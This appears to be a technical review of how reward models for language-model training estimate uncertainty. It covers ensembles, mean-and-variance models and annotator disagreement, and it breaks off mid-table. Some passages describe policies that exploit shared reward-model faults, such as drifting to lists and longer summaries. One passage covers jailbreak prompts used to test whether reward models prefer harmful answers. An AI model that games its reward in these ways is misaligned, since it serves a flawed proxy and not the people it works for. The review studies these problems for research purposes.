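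So the low correlation makes ensembles look somewhat worse than they are. But Gleave and Irving's suggestion that thousands of members might be enough looks optimistic. If the members' predictions are roughly normal, 42 members estimate the variance to within about 22%, compared with 100% for three. Most of the benefit of a larger ensemble should therefore have appeared with 42 members.

The oracle is also limited because it is itself a reward model, so a mistake it shares with the ensemble counts as correct. It also replaces a population of annotators with one probability, so its labels at 0.5 are the same whether the annotators were each unsure or disagreed with each other.

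*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* reports newer, small-scale experiments with an oracle that support using disagreement between members as a sign of error. The researchers trained one language model to write an answer and another to write an alternative that would make the members disagree. After training, more of the comparisons had both a wide spread and a prediction that reversed the oracle's preference.

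This is encouraging, but the spread may not fully explain the result. An ensemble is more likely to pick the wrong answer when its average prediction is near 0.5, where the same spread in margins also produces more variance in probability. The distance of a single model's probability from 0.5 might therefore predict these mistakes about as well.

### Members that share a pretrained model

Gleave and Irving attributed their weak results to the ensemble members being too similar, since all of them started from the same pretrained language model. Fine-tuning makes small changes to a network that is already good, so it needs few labels, but it also tends to leave the members similar to each other. Gleave and Irving suggested pretraining several smaller language models instead, but did not try it.

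Eisenstein and colleagues compared 25 reward models from five pretraining runs. When two of these models each picked the best of 64 summaries, they agreed much more often if they shared a pretraining run. Two models picking at random would agree 1.6% of the time.

| Parameters | Agreement, same pretraining | Agreement, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 59% | 30% |
| 770 million | 55% | 26% |
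| 3 billion | 43% | 26% |

At 220 million parameters, models with the same pretraining disagreed 59% as often as models with different pretraining. At 3 billion, the largest size, they disagreed 77% as often. Disagreement may therefore depend less on varied pretraining in larger models, although three sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Comparing reward models that share pretraining misses errors they have in common. At the largest size, a reward model gave an average score of 0.67 to a single random summary and 2.88 to the one it scored highest out of 64. Models with the same pretraining gave that top summary 2.63 on average, and models with different pretraining gave it 2.35. A model tends to overrate the summary it scores highest, so the lower scores from other models reveal part of the overestimate. They reveal 0.25 points of it when only the fine-tuning seed differs and 0.53 when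 the pretraining differs. Neither comparison would reveal an error common to all five pretraining runs.

These models also provide a better test on unfamiliar inputs than the earlier study. Gleave and Irving held out 2,284 comparisons of news summaries, but their main reward model agreed with people on 61.4% of them, against 61.8% for Reddit posts, so by that measure the news was barely harder. Eisenstein and colleagues instead trained language models to score highly on the reward models, which pushed their answers away from the original data. The reward models then ranked those answers less consistently, especially among models from different pretraining runs, so the spread rose on unfamiliar inputs, as it should.

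Varied pretraining also led to better choices. Ensembles of five 3-billion-parameter reward models chose the summary with the highest average score from 64 candidates. Their choice beat an ordinary summary 90.0% of the time when the members had different pretraining and 87.3% when they shared it, compared with 85.3% for a single reward model. A larger reward model trained on the same labels judged the summaries, but a separate language model also preferred the ensembles' choices.

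That doesn't show that the spread identified the errors, because averaging cancels some errors without using the spread. When Eisenstein and colleagues subtracted the members' standard deviation from the average score, the two ensembles' win rates fell slightly, to 89.5% and 87.2%. The same adjustment helped a little at the smallest size. Their results support the view that shared pretraining makes members alike, but they don't measure whether varied pretraining improves the correlation between spread and error.

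*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) offers some evidence on that point from robotics. It examines an ensemble of five output layers in which each member shares 89% of its parameters with the others. Five independently trained models were twice as well calibrated as this ensemble when predicting 100 steps ahead, but their spread was still too small, which left them far too confident.

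### Faults that all members share

The same was true of language models. Eisenstein and colleagues found several faults in answers from language models trained against an ensemble, even when its members had different pretraining. In a chat task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were lists. After training, about 50% of the model's answers were lists. In a summarisation task, the summaries and the longest passages copied from the source both doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

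Each member encouraged these changes when used alone, so the ensemble showed no disagreement that could flag them. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Suppose annotators slightly preferred longer summaries, and two reward models learned to add 0.04 and 0.06 points per extra word. For a summary that is ten words longer, the margins are 0.4 and 0.6, and the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.65. For one that is 100 words longer, the margins are 4 and 6, and the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.998. The spread in margins grows tenfold, while the spread in probabilities shrinks by two thirds. On either scale, both models score the longer summary higher, even if people would find it tedious.

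Pretraining with different seeds can't be expected to remove an error like this, because the ensemble members learn the same pattern from the same labels and their pretraining text comes from the same source. If the annotators were mistaken, more varied members could still learn the mistake, though in different ways.

### A comparison of four methods

*RewardUQ* brings the evidence closer to current practice by comparing four ways of estimating uncertainty. The first uses an ensemble of 20 small output networks on a frozen language model, and the second uses an ensemble of eight sets of added weights. The third switches off random parts of a single network 20 times and compares the resulting scores. The fourth uses the single output layer described earlier and calculates the uncertainty with a formula.

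The researchers started with either Qwen3 models, which are general language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or Skywork models. The Skywork models are versions of Qwen3 with up to 8 billion parameters that had already learned to score answers by training on about 26 million comparisons. The researchers trained the models on three datasets, with roughly 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested them on RewardBench.

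Each method gives an answer a score with an interval around it. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals for the two answers don't overlap. A ranking score then combines accuracy and confidence, rewarding confident correct predictions and penalising confident mistakes. For example, a model that is right on 80 of 100 pairs and confident about all 100 gets 0.40. If it is confident about only 60 of its correct predictions and 5 of its mistakes, it gets 0.58.

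No method was consistently best. The single output layer had the highest ranking score in most settings, but it scored below the small output networks on UltraFeedback, the smallest dataset. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that freeze the language model did much better with Skywork, but with the general Qwen3 models they did worse than methods that adjust the whole network. Increasing model size also improved the ranking score less and less, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

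Starting every ensemble member from the same good model can make them all more accurate while hiding the errors they share, so the benefit of a good starting model is consistent with Gleave and Irving's complaint about shared starts. Since every ensemble in *RewardUQ* shares a pretrained model, the comparison doesn't show what varied pretraining would add. The Skywork models might also pass on to every member any errors they learned from their 26 million comparisons.

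The calibration results look good. In the main results, for Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, the predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by less than 0.1 on average. The error of the upper and lower bounds was below 0.01, but this measure counts an error only when the observed frequency falls outside the bounds, so wide enough intervals always show no error.

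The intervals can also overstate uncertainty when the ensemble members disagree on the scores but agree on the margin between them. The upper bound on the probability of preferring A combines the highest plausible score for A with the lowest plausible score for B. If A's interval is 2 ± 1 and B's is 1 ± 1, the margin could range from −1 to 3, and the probability from 0.27 to 0.95. But if the members differ only by constant offsets, they all have a margin of 1 and agree on a probability of 0.73. *RewardUQ* uses a penalty to limit offsets, which should reduce this problem, though not necessarily on unfamiliar prompts.

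### What one label per pair can show

RewardBench lists one accepted answer per pair, so the true preference probabilities are unknown. *RewardUQ* therefore groups pairs with similar predictions and compares the average prediction in each group with the share of labels that match. This tests the probabilities of whole groups, not those of individual pairs.

If a model predicts 0.5 for 300 pairs, 100 like each of cases A, B and C, and half the labels favour the first answer, the model is perfectly calibrated. Yet its prediction is right for every pair in cases A and B and badly wrong for every pair in case C. *RewardUQ* enters each comparison twice, once in each order, so a model that always predicted 0.5 would have a calibration error of exactly zero.

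Checking whether the spread is wider where the model picks the wrong answer doesn't solve this problem. On evenly split pairs, even a model that knows the true probability will disagree with half the labels. So a spread that tracked only label noise would also seem to predict the model's mistakes.

The difficulty is easy to see in the squared error. Let q be the predicted probability of preferring A, p the true share of people who prefer A, and y a label that is 1 for A and 0 for B. Then

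average of (y − q)² = (p − q)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right is the model's error and the second is the variance of the label. One label per pair gives only their sum. But if two different people, chosen at random, label the same pair, their labels y₁ and y₂ are independent, and

average of (y₁ − q)(y₂ − q) = (p − q)²

The average product doesn't include the label variance. For example, suppose the prediction is 0.5. The product is 0.25 if the two labels match and −0.25 if they don't. When people split evenly, these cancel on average, so the estimated squared error is zero. When everyone prefers A, the labels always match and the product is always 0.25, which is the square of the true error, 0.5.

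A developer could compare this average between pairs with a wide spread and pairs with a narrow one. For predictions near 0.5, about 1,000 pairs in each group would be enough to detect a typical error of 0.13. The method needs no oracle and would work on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which already have several annotators per pair. It can distinguish the model's error from disagreement in the labels, but the average is zero in both case A and case B.

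### Disagreement among ten output layers

Without a test of this kind, the spread is easy to overinterpret. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) examine ten output layers on a shared, frozen language model, the arrangement in which offsets caused much of the spread in scores. They observe that the margins also vary, so the ten models differ by more than constant offsets. They conclude that the disagreement reflects "meaningful variance in learned preferences, rather than superficial noise".

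The margins rule out constant offsets as the whole explanation, but they don't rule out noise. Each output layer multiplies a list of 2,048 numbers representing an answer by its own list of weights. Because the two answers have different representations, ten untrained layers with random weights would also give different margins and pass the same test.

Random starting weights could well matter here. Banerjee and colleagues trained the layers for about 2,060 steps with a learning rate that started at 0.00001 and gradually decreased. Their optimiser usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step, so each weight would change by around 0.01 at most over the whole run. Starting weights for a layer of this size are typically 0.01 to 0.02. If the added layers started with such values, much of their final weights may be left over from the random start.

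Some of the variance may still be informative. One could test this by comparing it with the variance among untrained layers and checking whether it predicts errors. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the disagreement among the ten models to limited data and randomness in training. They may be right, but a variance above zero doesn't show how much each contributes, or whether the models disagree on the same examples as annotators.

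### Spread and disagreement among annotators

Singh and Pakrashi (2026) compared disagreement among models with disagreement among people, on images rather than chatbot answers, in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* They trained eight networks from three families on two tasks. In CIFAR-10H, 51 people labelled each of 10,000 test photographs of animals and vehicles. In FER+, up to ten people named the emotion on each face. All eight networks chose the same label on 50.4% of the photographs and 33.5% of the faces even though the people disagreed.

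The first figure sounds worse than it is, because a single dissenter among 51 people counts as division. If each person independently had a 2% chance of choosing an unusual label, only 36% of photographs would get a unanimous vote, the same share Singh and Pakrashi observed. In practice, dissent is probably concentrated on the harder images, but unanimity among 51 people is still a much stricter standard than unanimity among eight networks.

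The correlations are better evidence. Human disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.24 to 0.55 with the uncertainty of a single network, and its correlation with disagreement between networks was only modestly higher. The training labels may be part of the reason the correlations were not stronger. The networks trained on one label per photograph and, for faces, on the majority vote, which leaves out minority answers and so makes it hard for a network to learn how divided people are about a face.

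A spread that measured only epistemic uncertainty should not match human disagreement, because it should be narrow on a divisive image that resembles many in the training data and wide on an unfamiliar image that everyone would label the same way. Singh and Pakrashi treat the weak match between spread and disagreement as a failure, which it is for systems that use model uncertainty to decide when to ask a person.

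*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead trains an ensemble to match people's disagreement. It fits eight reward models so that the share of members scoring an answer higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. It uses MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and a set of Reddit summaries, with about four to eight labels per pair. In case B, four of the eight members should score the long answer higher and four the short one, however many labels there are. This ensemble would pass a test against annotators' votes, but a wide spread would not mean that it needed more data.

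Even if the spread matched the votes perfectly, this would not show that it tracks persistent disagreement, because Saravanan and colleagues proved that anonymous votes can't distinguish persistent disagreement from noise. In case A, where the answers are nearly identical, the votes would also split evenly, and the eight members would divide four to four.

A test of persistent disagreement therefore needs repeat labels. If MultiPref's annotators judged some of their old pairs again, developers could sort those pairs by spread and check whether persistent disagreement is greater among pairs with a wider spread.

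## Training models whose variance represents disagreement

The spread of an ordinary ensemble only weakly indicates where people disagree, but a developer can train a reward model to predict disagreement directly. Zhang and colleagues first checked whether this is necessary. Ordinary reward models might already give small margins to the pairs people disagree about, since an even split corresponds to a margin of zero.

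### Ordinary margins on contested pairs

Reward models with 8 billion parameters were trained on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and tested on 500 new pairs of answers from each dataset. One model learned to predict each answer's combined rating in HelpSteer2, on a scale from 1 to 5. Where annotators agreed on a winner, its predictions for the two answers differed by 1.57 points on average. Where most annotators called a tie, the gap was 0.86. Where annotators had significant preferences for opposite answers, it was 1.34, which is closer to the gap for agreed pairs than for ties.

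They use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well a model detects contested pairs. The AUROC is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen strongly contested pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

Ordinary reward models had AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.49 when a small reward margin was used to identify divisive pairs. Each test set contained only about 55 to 75 strongly contested pairs, so the standard error is about 0.04 and most of these results are indistinguishable from guessing. The lowest AUROC, 0.40, came from Nemotron, a 70-billion-parameter model, and suggests that its margins are, if anything, larger on contested pairs.

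Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority vote didn't help. The earlier result that a model's predicted probability approaches the share of labels each answer won doesn't apply here, because it requires many labels on the same pair and these pairs were new. To predict an even split on a new pair, a model must have learned which differences between answers people disagree about.

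A margin also can't distinguish a tie, as in case A, from a split, as in case B, because the right margin for both is zero. Representing the difference takes at least one more number.

### A mean and a variance for each answer

The usual choice is to have the model predict two numbers for each answer, a mean score M and a standard deviation S. The model treats the value that a person puts on the answer as a random draw from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. If the draws for two answers are independent, then

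P(A preferred to B) = Φ((M_A − M_B) / √(S_A² + S_B²))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below z. This is Thurstone's equation from 1927, with a standard deviation that can differ from answer to answer. If the means are 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 0.5, 92% of people prefer A. If both standard deviations are 2, only 64% do.

When the means are equal, the probability is 0.5 whatever the standard deviations are. An evenly split pair therefore gives no information about variance on its own. The model has to learn the variance from comparisons between answers with different means, where a larger variance represents more disagreement. Suppose the long answer in case B has a mean of 0, and a third answer has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the long answer's standard deviation is also 0.5, 99.8% of people should prefer the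 long answer. If its standard deviation is 3, only 74% should.

### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced models of this kind for chatbots and called the method "distributional preference learning". One version predicts a mean and a variance, and the other predicts a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores. The distribution is meant to represent the effect of hidden context, such as the annotator's identity. They stress that it does not represent uncertainty from limited data and need not narrow to a single value even with infinite data.

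They tested the method on HH-RLHF, a dataset of chatbot comparisons. Annotators chose the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the more harmless answer in the other half, but the reward model's input does not include which criterion they used. For example, if a user asks for an article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign, writing the article is more helpful but refusing is more harmless.

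One check used r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers' means. The rest comes from the variance within each answer's distribution, which should grow when the data mix two objectives. For the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. For the other version, r² was also lowest on the combined data (0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, in the same order).

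The second check used jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each prompt had one safe and one harmful answer, and Siththaranjan and colleagues counted how often the reward model scored the harmful one higher. They then tried a cautious rule that scores each answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution. For a normal distribution, this is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations.

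| Reward model | Training labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Evenly spaced scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Evenly spaced scores, 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

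Without the cautious rule, both distributional models preferred the harmful answer more often than the ordinary model did. The improvement therefore comes from the predicted distributions, which were wider for answers on which the two objectives conflict. The best version almost halved the rate at which the ordinary model preferred the harmful answer, but its accuracy was two percentage points lower.

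This is good evidence that a model can detect a conflict that nobody labelled for it. But the conflict was unusually clear, because the dataset's creators gave annotators two different instructions. The test also covers only the reward model's scores, not the behaviour of a chatbot trained on them.

### Learning from graded labels

Differences in taste are harder to detect. When Zhang and colleagues trained a mean-and-variance model with Siththaranjan and colleagues' loss, its AUROC for detecting them was 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2. The model picked the preferred answer only 53% of the time on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2, compared with 64 to 68% for ordinary models.

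That loss uses only which answer won, so Zhang and colleagues add ties and strengths of preference in their version. They assume that an annotator reports a tie when the values he or she gives the two answers differ by less than 0.5, a slight preference when the difference is 0.5 to 1.5, and a significant preference when it is larger. They train the model to match the share of annotators who gave each label.

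These grades provide information about variance even when a pair is evenly split. Suppose the two means are equal. If the difference between a person's two values has a standard deviation of 0.5, 68% of people should call a tie and almost nobody should have a significant preference. If the standard deviation is 3, only 13% should call a tie, and 62% should have a significant preference one way or the other. The first pattern resembles case A and the second case B.

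The new version raised the AUROC to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, with the same accuracy as ordinary models. Another model reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. For each answer, it predicts the share of annotators who would choose each rating from 1 to 5, and it treats the answer as divisive if both 1 and 5 are likely.

An AUROC of 0.65 is still modest. About 15% of HelpSteer2's pairs are strongly contested. If a developer used this model to flag 15% of the pairs, and its scores were roughly bell-shaped, about 27% of the flagged pairs would be strongly contested, compared with 15% if pairs were flagged at random. With a standard error of about 0.04, the gains over the earlier loss are also uncertain, especially the 0.01 gain for the mean-and-variance model on HelpSteer2.

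The model's most extreme predictions may be more reliable. Zhang and colleagues used it to rank the prompts in WildBench, a chatbot benchmark, and read the 50 it rated most divisive. For 21 of these prompts, some answers complied and others refused, and 8 prompts had an unclear task. Splits between complying and refusing accounted for only about 5% of the contested pairs in their own datasets, though WildBench's prompts may differ in other ways.

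### A variance without a scale

A more basic problem is that a model trained only on which answer won cannot learn the scale of its means and standard deviations. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged, because the number cancels from the numerator and denominator of the formula. For example, means of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 0.5 give the same 92% preference probability as means of 10 and 0 with standard deviations of 5.

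For some purposes this doesn't matter. The 1st percentile of every answer is multiplied by the same number, so the ranking and r² stay the same. But a rule that subtracts the variance from the mean can change its choice, because the variance is multiplied by the square of that number. Suppose answer A has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5, answer B has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the rule subtracts half the variance. A scores higher, 1.88 to 1.50. If all the means and standard deviations double, B scores higher, 2.0 to 1.5, although the two models make identical predictions about people.

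Since people only compare answers to the same prompt, the multiplier could in principle also vary from prompt to prompt. A larger variance on one prompt would then not show that its answers are more divisive than another's. Most prompts also have too few answers to determine the variances separately. Two answers give one preference probability but leave two unknowns, even after the offset and the multiplier are fixed. There are at least as many probabilities as unknowns only when a prompt has four or more answers, all compared with each other. In practice, the model has to rely on similarities between prompts to estimate the variances.

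Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two quality thresholds. Suppose 0 means "acceptable" and 2 means "excellent", and 84% of people find an answer at least acceptable while 16% find it excellent. In a normal distribution, these shares put the lower threshold one standard deviation below the mean and the upper threshold one above it. Since the thresholds are 2 points apart, the mean and standard deviation are both 1.

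If the shares for another answer are 69% and 31%, the thresholds are half a standard deviation from the mean on either side. The 2 points between them then equal one standard deviation, so the standard deviation is 2. The mean is again 1, but opinions of this answer are twice as spread out.

### Thresholds supplied by another model

Preference datasets rarely label each answer as acceptable or excellent, so Fang and colleagues created these labels by scoring every answer with either an existing reward model or a language model acting as a judge. They set the thresholds so that equal shares of answers fell below the lower one and above the upper one.

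This loses the information that made the thresholds useful. The proof assumes that each label comes from the value a randomly chosen person puts on the answer, but here every label comes from one judge. If the judge always gives an answer the same score, the share of verdicts above each threshold is either 0% or 100%. For an answer whose score is between the two thresholds, the only standard deviation that fits is zero, however much people disagree about the answer.

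Because a trained network won't fit each verdict exactly, it will learn how often the judge's scores cross the thresholds for answers it treats as similar. The resulting variance partly reflects the network's uncertainty about the judge's verdicts. The human comparisons still influence the ratio of the means to the standard deviations, but their scale comes from the judge.

The experiments don't separate the benefit of a fixed scale from that of the judge's verdicts. Without thresholds, a mean-and-variance model trained on MultiPref was right on 73.2% of RewardBench pairs, about the same as the 71.7% for an ordinary model. With thresholds, accuracy rose to between 78.4% and 82.1%, depending on the judge. But the judge's verdicts also contain information about which answers are good, which could help even a model that doesn't represent variance. Training an ordinary reward model on the same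 verdicts would show how much of the gain comes from that information. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, one of the threshold models scored 58.2%, slightly below the ordinary model's 59.3%.

HelpSteer2 may already offer a better source of thresholds. Its individual annotators rated answers from 1 to 5, so the share who gave at least a 3 or at least a 5 could serve the same purpose. Zhang and colleagues' cut-offs at 0.5 and 1.5 also fix the scale, because multiplying everything by ten would change the predicted share of ties.

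### What the variance leaves out

Even with a scale that comes from people, the variance doesn't distinguish noise from persistent disagreement. The second answer in the threshold example has a standard deviation of 2, so its variance is 4. That variance could come entirely from fixed differences of opinion between people, entirely from day-to-day fluctuations around a typical opinion that everyone shares, or from any mixture in which the two variances add up to 4. In every case, 69% of ratings would be above the lower threshold and 31% above the upper one.

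Siththaranjan and colleagues count both a person's identity and their momentary errors as hidden context. Zhang and colleagues therefore go further than their labels allow when they claim that the learned variance reflects how divisive an answer is. Separating differences between people from momentary errors would again take repeat labels from the same people.

The formula also assumes that a person's values for two answers are independent, but persistent tastes make them correlated. Suppose half of people value the long answer at 1 and the short one at −1, and the other half do the reverse. Each answer has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the formula gives the difference a variance of 2. But the difference is always 2 or −2, so its variance is 4. Zhang and colleagues allow for a correlation between the two values during training, but they base it on the share of ties, so it can't represent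 a negative correlation like the one in this example.

### An ensemble that matches the votes

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* avoids the independence assumption by using a set of reward models as the distribution. Each member scores all the answers, so it can consistently give long answers higher scores. The error is the average squared difference between the weighted share of members that score one answer above the other and the share of people who prefer that answer.

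The method first trains one reward model on the annotators' vote shares. It trains each later model on the error that the existing models leave, then readjusts all the weights. The paper proves that the number of models needed grows only in proportion to 1 divided by the permitted error, regardless of how many people there are.

In experiments on four datasets, ensembles of two to four reward models predicted annotators' vote shares with lower error than any single reward model could achieve. But this comparison reduces a single model's output to one vote for its preferred answer. When annotators split 70 to 30 on a pair of answers, the lowest error that one vote can have is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, whereas an ordinary Bradley-Terry model could predict a probability of 0.7 and have no error. The experiments therefore don't show that an ensemble predicts vote shares better than a single model's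 probabilities do. The ensemble's advantage is that it provides several distinct rankings, which a developer could use to train several different chatbots.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* points out that infinitely many mixtures of preferences can produce the same vote shares, and aims to find any one that fits. It does not claim that its rankings belong to real groups of people. It also assumes that every annotator has a fixed preference between any two answers, so when annotators waver, it represents that noise as a difference in viewpoint.

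With few annotators, the vote shares are noisy. If a population is evenly split and four people from it vote, even a perfect ensemble would have an average error of about 0.06 when tested against the votes.

### Spread that should vanish and spread that should remain

The members of an ensemble trained to match votes should disagree whenever people do. In an ensemble whose members differ only in their random seeds, by contrast, every member is trained to predict the same probability, so disagreement between members is a shortcoming that more data should reduce.

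| Labels on a pair | Seed ensemble | Vote-matching ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited, evenly split | every member predicts 0.5 | half the members favour each answer |
| Unlimited, unanimous | every member favours the same answer | every member favours the same answer |
| None on anything similar | members may agree or disagree | members may agree or disagree |

Both approaches have trouble with the last row, where the training data don't settle a question. A wide spread in the vote-matching ensemble or a large variance in a mean-and-variance model may then reflect extrapolation rather than disagreement. A large variance represents disagreement only where there is enough data to learn it.

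The distinction also affects methods that reduce an answer's score when its variance is high. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives such a reduction by supposing that an adversary can shift the distribution of scores downwards but is penalised for doing so. For a normal distribution, the resulting score is the mean minus variance/(2β). The paper sets β to the same value as the coefficient that discourages a language model from moving away from its original behaviour during training.

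Hahami and colleagues say that this penalty is useful only if the variance tracks true epistemic uncertainty. The penalty should therefore disappear as data accumulate. Siththaranjan and colleagues' cautious rule penalises answers because people disagree about them or objectives conflict, and that penalty should remain. The formulas are similar enough that a developer could easily put the wrong variance into either one.

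The literature doesn't always distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. *RewardUQ* uses its upper and lower bounds only for epistemic uncertainty, but *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses the same predicted distribution to measure the model's confidence and to capture disagreement among annotators. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey, describes the variance of a predicted reward distribution as a direct signal of aleatoric uncertainty. Whether the variance is such a signal depends on how the model was trained and tested.

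### URM and its ensemble

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, tried to measure both kinds of uncertainty. Their model, URM, predicts a mean and a variance for each of several ratings of an answer, such as helpfulness and coherence, and they call the variance aleatoric uncertainty. They also trained three URMs with different random seeds and called the largest gap between the models' scores epistemic uncertainty. Because the models learn from numerical ratings, their scores have a fixed scale and no arbitrary offsets.

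One way of training URM draws a score at random from the predicted distribution and penalises its squared distance from the annotators' rating R. The average penalty is (M − R)² + S², where M and S are the predicted mean and standard deviation, so it is smallest when S is zero. Lou and colleagues recognised this problem and found that S shrank to around 0.01. This version had the best accuracy on RewardBench, but its variance barely reflects disagreement among annotators.

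For their uncertainty tests, Lou and colleagues therefore used a version trained to maximise the likelihood of the ratings. For answers that the model can't tell apart, the best variance is then the average squared difference between the rating and the predicted mean. This average rises when people's ratings are scattered, but also when the predicted mean is wrong. The ratings may also have contained little disagreement. If they used the original release of HelpSteer2, which leaves out the individual labels and the most contested examples, the variance mostly reflects rating differences between similar answers, not between people judging the same answer.

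To simulate unfamiliar inputs, Lou and colleagues used multiplication questions with random numbers, such as 233 × 6124. The gap between the three models was larger on these questions than on samples from the training data, as an epistemic measure should be, but so was the supposedly aleatoric variance. People with a calculator would not disagree about whether 1,426,892 is the right answer, and all three example answers that Lou and colleagues list are correct. The variance therefore seems to respond to unfamiliar inputs, which the gap between models is meant to measure. Lou and colleagues report no test in which people's labels became noisier while the inputs stayed familiar.

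### PURM and its single score

Sun, Cheng and colleagues ran both kinds of test in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025). Their model, PURM, also predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each answer, but learns them from comparisons. It calculates a preference probability by averaging the logistic function over the possible differences between two answers' scores.

Sun and colleagues measure an answer's uncertainty as the average overlap between its distribution and those of many other answers, where overlap ranges from 0 to 1. They don't use the standard deviation itself because its importance depends on how far apart the means are. If two distributions both have a standard deviation of 1, the overlap is 1 when their means are equal, 0.61 when the means are 2 apart, and 0.14 when they are 4 apart.

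With this measure, PURM can rate an answer of middling quality as more uncertain than an excellent or terrible one, even if all the standard deviations are the same. This is because the middling answer's reward distribution overlaps with those of more other answers.

To simulate aleatoric uncertainty, Sun and colleagues reversed a fraction of the training labels. PURM's uncertainty rose as the fraction approached one half and fell beyond it, where the model became confident in the reversed preferences. To simulate epistemic uncertainty, they compared ordinary chat data with five datasets of mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text. PURM's uncertainty was higher on these unfamiliar datasets.

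The second result may have another explanation. Sun and colleagues averaged the overlap between answers within each dataset. The chat data come from RewardBench, which pairs good answers with worse ones, so their mean rewards should be far apart. If the other datasets contain answers of more even quality, their overlap would be higher even if they were just as similar to PURM's training data.

Sun and colleagues also tested an ensemble of five Bradley-Terry models, using the standard deviation of the five scores as the measure of uncertainty. It showed no clear pattern when they reversed labels, and it was about the same on every dataset. They count both results as failures, but the first is not necessarily one, since a measure of epistemic uncertainty shouldn't rise just because labels are evenly split. The second is a real weakness, which could be due to constant offsets between the models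 that add the same spread to every answer.

| Measure | Noisier labels | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| URM's variance ("aleatoric") | no test reported | rises |
| Gap between three URMs ("epistemic") | no test reported | rises |
| PURM's overlap | rises | rises |
| Spread of five Bradley-Terry models | no clear pattern | about the same |

None of these measures has been shown to respond to only one of the two sources. PURM may detect both, but a high score doesn't indicate which is present. A developer could test whether two measures separate the sources by varying label noise and familiarity independently, then checking whether one measure changes only with the noise and the other only with familiarity.

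Another approach is to take the two measures from different data. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, estimates epistemic uncertainty from disagreement within an ensemble and aleatoric uncertainty from variability among annotators. The aleatoric estimate then comes from people instead of a network's extrapolation, but it still combines annotators' noise with their lasting differences.

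Sun and colleagues' label reversals are ambiguous in the same way. Randomly reversing 30% of the labels could represent either frequent mistakes or a minority with firm opposite preferences, and PURM would assign the same uncertainty to both.

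## Mistakes in the labels that the spread cannot show

When Sun and colleagues reversed more than half of their training labels, their model became confident in the reversed preferences. Annotators can have the same effect if most of them consistently choose answers they would reject with better information.

### A confident error

Suppose a user asks whether two common medicines are safe to take together, and they are not. Annotators compare a fluent answer that says the combination is safe with a clumsy one that says it is unsafe. The fluent answer is preferred by 90% of annotators, and the other 10% know about the interaction and choose the clumsy one. Each annotator makes the same choice when asked again, but all of them would prefer the clumsy answer if they knew the facts.

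| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| How often people contradict themselves | 0% |
| How often two people disagree | 18% |
| Hidden ties | none |
| Predicted preference for the wrong answer, given enough labels | 0.90 |
| Standard error of that prediction with 20 labels | 0.067 |
| Standard error with 2,000 labels | 0.007 |
| Preference for the wrong answer if everyone knew the facts | 0 |

When a single label favours the wrong answer 90% of the time, noise, disagreement and spread are all low. Collecting more labels only makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The majority of three labels is wrong 97% of the time, and the majority of five is wrong 99% of the time.

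The earlier test that uses two people's labels would give an error of zero, because 0.9 is exactly the share of people who choose the wrong answer. Varied pretraining wouldn't help either, since every member would learn the same mistake from the labels.

Only data from a different source would help, as in Young's example of the hidden switch. The standard formula at least counted the uncertainty as epistemic in that example, but here it gives zero epistemic uncertainty because every member predicts 0.9.

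### Why choices don't reveal which ones are mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no record of people's choices, mistakes included, is large enough to recover what they value without further assumptions. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what the person values, and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, and every reward function can be paired with a planner that produces that behaviour.

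An annotator who picks the fluent answer could therefore fit any of these descriptions.

| What the annotator values | How the annotator chooses |
|---|---|
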